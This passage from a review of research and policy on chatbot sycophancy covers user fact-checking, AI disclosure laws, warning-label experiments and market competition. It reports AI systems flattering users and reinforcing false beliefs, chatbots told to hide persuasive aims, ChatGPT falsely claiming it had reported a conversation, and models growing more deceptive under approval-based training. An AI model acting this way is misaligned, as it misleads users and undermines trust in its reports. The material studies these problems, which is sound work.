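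There is less evidence that surprise prompts people to check. One participant in the study of calibrated trust reported checking more when an answer seemed illogical, when a mistake would matter more, or when they knew too little to judge the answer. But when Warren and colleagues asked people whether they checked only answers that seemed obviously false, the average response was close to neutral. Some people may dismiss a surprising answer without checking it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that users may discount advice that contradicts their initial assumption and grow more confident when the advice agrees with it.

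The most detailed experiment suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Eighty-two people consulted non-AI sources for every question, and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots less checked more, but whether the answer was correct made no detectable difference. The questions were trivia, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, so few participants would have had a firm opinion for the chatbot to contradict.

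Even if most people have fixed habits, a minority who check selectively could be enough to reward sycophancy. Suppose the remaining 54 people in that experiment checked only surprising answers. The overall checking rate would be 41% for unsurprising answers and 68% for surprising ones. That 27-point gap is slightly larger than the 25-point gap that guarantees some sycophancy in the example with precisions of 0.5 and 0.9.

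Real checks are also far from perfect. Cheng and Reshidi argue that noisy checks would provide weaker evidence, but the incentive to avoid scrutiny would remain. Some errors, however, systematically favour false claims. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) found that searching improved students' judgements of true headlines but not significantly those of false ones. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) found that people who searched with an article's own wording often got poorer results and believed misinformation more. A user who pastes a chatbot's claim into a search engine may have the same problem. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, visiting ordinary websites didn't predict more accurate answers, though consulting another AI source did.

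### Choosing which answers to check

According to the theory, random checks work better than checks prompted by surprise, at least when advertised reliability is high. If an auditor samples answers at random, whether by choice or because the law requires it, the company has a fairly small incentive to exaggerate. An auditor who investigates complaints may mostly see answers that users disliked, which would give the company a reason to agree with users. If the auditor checked only agreeable answers, the company could avoid scrutiny by making its answers bolder.

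Auditors would still need to look for exaggeration, which can entrench a false belief too. For example, a user might think a theory has modest promise, and a chatbot with slightly favourable evidence might call it a breakthrough. Under Cheng and Reshidi's definition, this is exaggeration because the chatbot goes further than the user's own opinion, though most people would call it flattery.

Individual users can't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking. Before reading the answers, a user could decide which ones to check, so that her choice doesn't depend on which ones surprise her. This would help her catch mistakes that fit what she already believes, but it would change the company's incentives only if many users did the same.

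Another possibility is to publish how reliable a model is in each domain. Cheng and Reshidi don't examine this, but their theory suggests it could remove the reputational motive. If users knew and believed the model's precision on compensation law, the company would gain nothing by making the model look better. Inflated scores could make matters worse, since higher advertised precision makes avoiding checks more valuable.

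Published scores might also help users choose what to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research in which telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch errors and rely on it more appropriately. According to the paper, such specific information is more promising than general reminders that errors are possible. If users then checked all answers in a weak domain at the same high rate, it would matter less whether an answer surprised them, and the chatbot's incentive to agree with them should shrink. But such scores are practical only for subjects that have test questions with known answers.

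## Disclosure rules: AI labels, sycophancy warnings and revealed instructions

Reliability scores for each subject would be an unusually detailed disclosure, since most chatbot disclosure laws require only a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Researchers have compared that notice with a warning that the chatbot may wrongly agree with the user, and with a copy of the chatbot's instructions. Showing people the instructions halved the chatbot's influence in an experiment published in August 2026, but that chatbot was used to change people's minds rather than to please them.

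### What companies must tell users

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article doesn't prescribe what the notice should look like, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

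California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, includes the law's text as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). Operators must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". They must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. Operators must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

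New York's rule covers adults as well as minors and applies even if no one would be misled. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), operators of AI companions must notify users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The notice must state that "the user is not communicating with a human". According to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, the state defines a companion as a system that simulates a human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Maine, Texas and Utah have also passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

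None of these notices has to mention sycophancy, and a company could comply with all of them even if its chatbot agreed with everything users typed.

California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, is one of two newer laws that regulate what a chatbot does. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

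The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that minors use, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to almost any conversational AI system that adapts to its user, with exceptions for systems confined to purposes such as customer service. An operator may offer the banned features to adults only after checking their age, and a user's own statement is not enough. Adults who skip the check should therefore get the less flattering version too.

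The ban also covers using personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. That restriction could weaken one cause of entrenchment, because chatbots with memory become more sycophantic when they have stored a user's false belief.

The law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A student who has written a good essay deserves praise, but an operator facing a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation might prefer a chatbot that never gives any. The law could cause the same overcorrection as a badly chosen agreement penalty in training.

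### Labels that identify a chatbot as AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra, for two to six turns. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

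One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds and then a banner throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This rules out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

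Almost all the people shown the label noticed it, since 97.8% of them recalled it correctly. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Of those shown no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

In the second experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not detectably change what they thought of the chatbot or of their own conduct.

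AI labels may still be useful where people don't already know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people scrolling through a social media feed may not know who or what produced a post. Young children might also be less certain than adults that they are talking to a machine. Both experiments recruited adults, but many of the new laws aim mainly to protect minors.

But the label may not address the false belief of someone in a delusional spiral. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots' claims to be sentient were more common in longer conversations. A user who believes that ChatGPT has become conscious already knows that it isn't human, so New York's required notice would not contradict the belief that it is conscious and might even seem to support it.

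### Warnings that a chatbot may wrongly agree

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested two explicit warnings. They recruited 2,800 people and included 2,610 in the analysis. Participants had experienced something very similar to one of four ambiguous disputes, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. Each had an eight-turn conversation with a version of GPT-4o about their own dispute. The model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

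There were four groups, including one that saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- The AI label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy warning began by identifying the chatbot as AI and continued: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longer warning repeated all of this and added that research had found such behaviour to be bad for people's relationships and well-being.

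The table shows how each group differed from the group with no label, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The largest effect, −0.18, means that the average person in the warned group gave a lower rating than about 57% of the people who saw no label. Brackets contain the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Longer warning |
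| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
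| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The explicit warnings made participants a little more sceptical of the chatbot but did not reliably change how they judged themselves or what they planned to do. The longer warning also made participants rate the replies as lower in quality. Neither warning reduced their sense that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them.

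The paper's title somewhat overstates these results. Warned participants were slightly less sure that they had been in the right (−0.08 and −0.09), and these estimates are close to the statistically significant −0.11 for objectivity. The gap is too small to establish that warnings change people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The researchers had planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. The two explicit warnings met that standard in only one of four tests, willingness to repair the conflict under the longer warning, so a small benefit remains possible.

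The experiment also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence remained despite the warnings, because all participants talked to the sycophantic version and rated their own conduct only afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier research, including work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), for evidence that such a chatbot makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

Marvel and Ju similarly found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions (*Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, 2026, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues).

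### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same card as the group with the AI label, plus additional details. In a highlighted box, participants read that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and which position it would argue for. The card also disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide this aim, quoted the first part of its instructions word for word, and explained that it would use facts, data and expert opinions. The banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was trying to change the participant's opinion.

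Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the group whose notice revealed the chatbot's instructions, about half as much as in the other two groups. Compared with the AI label alone, revealing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The chatbot ran on a separate server with no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not have adapted its arguments to the notice.

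Participants who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but not significantly angrier. They did not rush to finish, writing an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group with no label.

The remaining 6.3 points don't necessarily mean the disclosure failed, because someone who knows a campaigner is biased can still learn from a well-sourced fact. For the same reason, a drop in persuasion doesn't always mean people are judging better. The experiment concerned policies people can reasonably support or oppose, so it didn't measure whether the disclosure made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

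A strict rule on disclosing intent might require a company to reveal that its chatbot has instructions to steer users away from unsupported beliefs, which could make the chatbot less effective at correcting delusions. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, however, telling participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no clear difference to how far their belief fell.

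The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Costello and colleagues disclosed the chatbot's aim, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also revealed that it had been told to hide that aim. Discovering a deception may put people on their guard more than learning that someone disagrees with them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr only tested the disclosures together, so we can't tell whether the concealment made the difference. The evidence against popular conspiracy theories may also be strong enough to persuade even people who know the chatbot's aim.

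### Why the warnings did less than the instructions

Revealing the instructions reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, about three times the estimated effect of the explicit warnings on people's belief that they were in the right. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, topics and measures, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

Much of the difference may come from how much new information each notice contained. The AI label repeated what nearly everyone already knew. The sycophancy warning was more informative, but because it used the word "may", people had to guess how often the chatbot would agree wrongly. The card with the instructions described exactly what this chatbot would do in this conversation.

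This example uses invented figures to show how much of a false belief can survive a vague warning. Suppose a woman is 50% sure she was right in a quarrel. An honest adviser would take her side 70% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong.

- If she assumes that the chatbot is honest, its support should raise her confidence to 70%.
- If a warning leads her to assume that one reply in four is flattery, support has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 70% = 77.5% if she was right and 0.25 + 0.75 × 30% = 47.5% if she was wrong. Her confidence should rise to 77.5/(77.5 + 47.5), or 62%.
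- If she reads that the chatbot has instructions to support her whatever happened, its support carries no information, and she should stay at 50%.

Even a perfect reasoner would therefore keep more than half of the unjustified increase after the vague warning, and people may discount less than a perfect reasoner would. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not see a general warning as relevant to them, since they often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

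The chatbots were also doing different things. A campaigner who wants to change someone's mind gives that person something to resist, and research on advertising suggests that people become more critical when they recognise a persuasion tactic. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so the user may have nothing to argue against. One result from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr complicates this explanation. Some participants already supported the policy, and the chatbot had instructions to make them agree "even more", which is close to what a sycophantic chatbot does. These people argued back less overall, but the researchers found no significant sign that they reacted less strongly to the disclosure.

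Another possibility is that people can discount claims about a tax policy more easily than praise for their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on flattery between people, in which compliments influenced behaviour even when the recipient recognised them as insincere. They suggest the chatbot may have influenced participants by making them feel understood, a feeling that the warnings did not reduce.

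But the topic alone can't explain the results. Marvel and Ju's participants discussed politics, and warnings still didn't prevent overconfidence. This result better fits the idea that general warnings are too vague, or that agreement is harder to resist than persuasion. An experiment that combined each kind of notice with each kind of chatbot could distinguish between these explanations.

### Sycophancy that nobody wrote down

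The chatbot in the warning experiment also had written instructions, which required it to side with the user and forbade it to reveal the instructions. None of the three banners disclosed this, so a natural next step would be to show the instructions to another group. If that reduced people's unjustified belief that they were right, it would support a disclosure rule for companion apps whose operators tell a chatbot to flatter its users.

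Most of the sycophancy described in earlier sections does not come from such an instruction. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, came from training, and the company did not catch it in its own checks. Publishing the model's instructions would not have warned anyone about it. No study has shown that revealing instructions works against sycophancy that arose in training.

When a user raises a subject, a company could display how often its chatbot has been measured to be sycophantic about it. Anthropic's classifier, for example, found sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality. Such a figure would be more specific than warning users that the chatbot "may" wrongly agree with them, although nobody has tested how users would react. The figure would depend on an automated grader that can make mistakes, and it wouldn't identify which replies were sycophantic.

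That last problem is serious because users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Someone may therefore accept that 38% of such conversations involve flattery and still assume that hers does not.

A rule that covered only written instructions could also create a bad incentive. Participants who saw the persuasive chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company that expected the same reaction might delete "agree with the user" from its instructions and train the model on examples of agreement instead. Users would get the same flattery, but the disclosed instructions would no longer mention it. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover what a company rewards in training and how the finished model behaves.

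### How disclosures can fail in everyday use

People may stop noticing a message they see repeatedly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list this as a limitation of their study, since participants saw the card once and had one short conversation. Over Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, a notice every three hours could have appeared about 100 times, each time repeating something he already knew. No published experiment shows whether a sycophancy warning's small effect on trust lasts that long. Varying the wording, or showing the warning only when a conversation becomes one-sided, might help, but the second would require an error-prone monitor like the Epistemic Auditor.

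A label might also give people a false sense of protection. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern, citing studies in which people who wrongly thought they understood an AI system relied on its advice more. In their own study, however, the explicit warnings lowered trust. The greater danger may be that legislators and companies treat a banner as a solution and put off changing the model. A banner costs a company almost nothing, while retraining a model to disagree when it should is expensive and may annoy users.

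A disclosure can be false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on what the company operating it reports, and they argue that such notices should be legally binding and open to audit. The chatbot can't be trusted to supply the information. The chatbots in both experiments were instructed not to reveal their instructions, and ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI. Both experiments showed the notice outside the conversation, where the chatbot couldn't alter or dispute it, and a real interface would need to do the same.

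Disclosure would also hurt honest persuaders. Revealing the instructions lowered people's opinion of the campaign even though the chatbot was supposed to argue with evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect governments and other institutions to face similar reactions if they use chatbots to inform the public. A health agency that openly instructed its chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose some influence to a rival source that disclosed nothing.

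Finally, some users want agreement and will accept it knowingly. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among chatbots in a separate study, more than half picked the sycophantic one. To someone seeking validation, a warning that the chatbot will "agree with and validate you" could read like an advertisement. The warnings did make people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, which might protect those who leave. But the prospect of losing users also gives a company a reason not to display such a warning unless its competitors must too.

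## Whether user choice and competition reward agreement

The worry about losing users and many of the proposals rest on the assumption that people return to chatbots that agree with them and that companies profit as a result. Two large experiments from 2026 appear to give conflicting results. In one, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side, while in the other, making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable made people want it slightly less. The answer matters for policy because competition between companies could either spread sycophancy or help limit it.

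### Agreement in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either a reply that took the writer's side or one that agreed with the forum users.

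In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as justified. The other half got a version instructed to treat their actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (quoted in the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows how people who got the agreeing version differed from those who got the disagreeing one, in points on a seven-point scale.

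| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly affected these two outcomes. In messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of the disagreeing group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the agreeing group.

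People who had talked with the agreeing version about a real conflict also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They trusted it more and thought its replies were better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The 13% is about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, so the disagreeing version must still have scored around 4.7, above the midpoint. That is surprisingly high for a chatbot told to treat its users' behaviour as morally unacceptable. The experiment also recorded only whether people said they would come back, not whether they did.

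### Ordinary advice on 30 decisions

Unlike the experiments on personal conflicts, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that did not use a chatbot. The study's 1,510 participants, all American adults, each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a share fund, how much of $3 to give to a stranger and how large a taxpayer's bill would be. Most of the decisions involved real money.

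Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, or a more sycophantic version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap at about 1.00, not significantly different from the gap without a chatbot.

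Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean better judgement. If one group leans towards the right answer and the other towards the wrong one, a chatbot that moves both towards the middle helps only the second. But on tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on average. The chatbot may still have pushed some of them further in the wrong direction.

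Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and correct for it. A user who expects three arguments for her side and hears only two may take that as a reason for doubt. Sycophancy would then mislead her only if it exceeded what she was used to. She resembles the informed user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, and the explanation fits the finding that frequent AI users converged more than occasional ones. But the evidence on mechanisms is mostly correlational, and the experiment didn't measure how much sycophancy people expected.

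### How both results can be true

The two teams compared different things. Judging from the figures, people in the live experiment on personal conflicts rated themselves about 5.2 for being in the right after talking to the agreeing version and 4.2 after the disagreeing one. If people who talked to no chatbot would have rated themselves 4.9, agreement would account for 0.3 of the one-point difference and condemnation for the other 0.7. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, agreement would account for all of it.

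The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues points towards the first case, because its sycophantic chatbot left users no more certain of their views than its neutral one did.

The disagreeing version wasn't necessarily right either. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some people the chatbot condemned had probably done little wrong, and a greater willingness to apologise does not always mean better judgement.

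The subject matters too. A chatbot helping with a tax bill has the tax schedule and can do the sums, so even slanted advice may contain something useful. But in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, the information the user most needed. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but sharing $3 with a stranger doesn't threaten anyone's view of themselves as a good friend. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when the subject is tied to a person's identity.

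Neither team observed long use. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*), and a four-minute conversation about a lottery ticket leaves little time for that to happen.

Neither experiment studied people in a delusional spiral. If OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania applied to Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,510 participants, about one of them would have had such signs. Even a severe effect on that person would not have noticeably changed the average. The convergence result is therefore good news about everyday advice but provides very little evidence about cases like Allan Brooks's.

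### What people enjoy and what changes their minds

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views on four political topics more extreme and more certain. The chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, the standard models in those experiments did not affect political attitudes, while versions designed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

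People enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them, but they became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in their transcripts. Flattery was the weakest predictor of whether opposing groups converged, and the share of arguments supporting the user was the strongest.

If this holds more widely, a company could keep much of what users enjoy and remove much of what entrenches their beliefs by offering a friendly chatbot that presents evidence from both sides. The experiments on personal conflicts suggest a limit to this approach. In those experiments, the agreeing chatbot endorsed what people had done, and a friendlier tone did not significantly change the effect of endorsing or condemning them. Friendly disagreement may therefore not satisfy users who want to hear that they were right.

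### Whether the market is pushing towards more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and made some of these choices count. About 65% did. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower with the more sycophantic version, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Participants also rated that version slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

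These differences are too small to show that people dislike sycophancy, but they give no sign that people want more of it than they already get. A newer model had a much larger effect on demand, with participants 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

Demand may therefore rise with agreement up to a moderate level and then flatten or fall. A chatbot that supports its users would appeal to them more than one that condemns them, as Cheng and colleagues found, but giving more than ordinary support would not increase its appeal further. If so, a company has little reason to make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic and may lose users by making it much less so.

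To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend from 2024 onwards.

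The comparison covers only the first reply to a practical question, so it would miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation or appears mainly when users are distressed. Individual lapses can also occur while the average stays flat. OpenAI released its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly because users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Users might eventually tire of a sycophantic chatbot, but a company that relies on short tests may release it before they do.

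### When competition between biased chatbots helps

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that several biased chatbots can serve a user well even if none of them shares her interests. Their condition is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to her own. It requires weights w1, w2 and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

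w1U1 + w2U2 + … + c

is never more than ε away from u. Here U1 is the value the first company places on an outcome, U2 is the value the second places on it, u is the value to the user, and c is any constant.

If the condition holds, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned chatbot in every stable outcome (one where no company can gain by changing only its own chatbot). In one version of the theorem, she consults all the chatbots. This version applies when a perfectly aligned chatbot could show her the best choice. In another version, she evaluates the chatbots and then uses only the one that serves her best.

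The researchers give the example of drug companies that offer chatbots to doctors. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of patients need company A's drug, half need company B's, and the doctor can't tell which drug a patient needs. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Each company cares about this benefit too, but it gains an extra 0.8 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.8 when she prescribes its rival's.

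- If A has the only chatbot and it always recommends A's drug, patients get 0.5 on average and A gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.
- If A's chatbot is honest, patients get 1. A also gets 1, because its gains and losses on prescriptions cancel, so A prefers the biased chatbot.
- If B enters the market while A's chatbot is still biased, and the doctor keeps following A's advice, B gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. B could get 1 by offering an honest chatbot, which the doctor would prefer to A's.

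The companies' biases are equal and opposite, so the average of their payoffs always equals the patients' benefit. Whenever that benefit is less than 1, at least one company also gets less than 1 and would gain by becoming honest. Once both are honest, neither can gain by slanting its advice, because the doctor can rely on the other company.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts, each producing a slightly different set of judgements. The best weighted average of these judgements matched a target set of ethical judgements with about half the error of the best single prompt, and matched average human film ratings with about 25 to 30% of the error. A simple average did worse than the best single prompt on films. The theorem relies on the companies' incentives, so the user doesn't need to find the right weights,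 but someone who just takes a majority vote among chatbots shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the user knows how each chatbot behaves, uses it as well as possible and draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and say later work should prioritise more realistic assumptions.

### Why a shared bias defeats this remedy

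Biases can cancel only if they point in different directions. Suppose both drug companies instead gain 0.8 when the doctor prescribes the drug she already favoured and lose 0.8 when she doesn't, perhaps because doctors cancel subscriptions to chatbots that contradict them. If she favours A's drug, a chatbot that always agrees earns either company 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, while an honest one earns it 1, so neither company has a reason to change. Every weighted average of their aims contains the same bias, so the theorem no longer guarantees the doctor anything useful.

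Sycophancy looks much more like this second case, because all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's side on average. Collina and colleagues' tests on ethics and films would not have revealed this bias, because the models judged fixed scenarios and titles without first hearing a user's opinion.

Consulting more chatbots could even make matters worse. Suppose a user who is 50% confident in a suspicion about her neighbour asks five chatbots, all of which would support it whether or not it was true. Their agreement is not evidence that she is right, but if she treats each reply as independent evidence that multiplies her odds by 1.5, as in the earlier simulations, her confidence rises to 88%.

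A second chatbot can still help if it is less inclined to agree or hasn't spent weeks discussing the user's theory. Gemini may have helped Brooks because it had no long history of agreeing with him, but his case doesn't show that competition gave Google a reason to make Gemini more honest.

### Competing for an audience's approval

Companies usually compete for customers who see what a chatbot writes but not whether it is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition in sales, elections and social media. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Another language model played 20 audience members, who explained their reactions and chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning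 messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models usually won more often against their original versions, but they also became less truthful, despite instructions to stick to the facts. The table shows how often a separate model detected each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
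| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

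Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off in sales look steeper than it was. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, the same model's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The gain also reflects a win rate of about 56% in head-to-head comparisons, rather than an increase in products sold. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by roughly half while its win rate barely changed, so deception doesn't seem to have won it customers.

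Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. These experiments don't measure sycophancy directly, because nobody in them held a false belief that a chatbot might reinforce. But they show that selecting messages for approval can reduce honesty even when nobody asks for lies, much as training on users' ratings did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

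The theorem and these simulations lead to opposite conclusions largely because their customers know different things. Collina and colleagues' user can work out how well each chatbot would serve her, so she chooses an honest one, whereas El and Zou's audience sees two messages and picks the more appealing. Real users seem closer to El and Zou's audience when a chatbot agrees with them, since participants in the experiments on personal conflicts thought the agreeing replies were better and often called the chatbot objective or fair.

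Better information would help people who want accurate advice but can't tell which chatbot provides it. It would do less for people who want validation. According to the theorem, competition will give users what they value, and if a user values agreement, the chatbot that agrees most serves her best by that standard. She needs only one company willing to offer such a chatbot, however many compete.

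## Audits, incident notices and pay rules for chatbot companies

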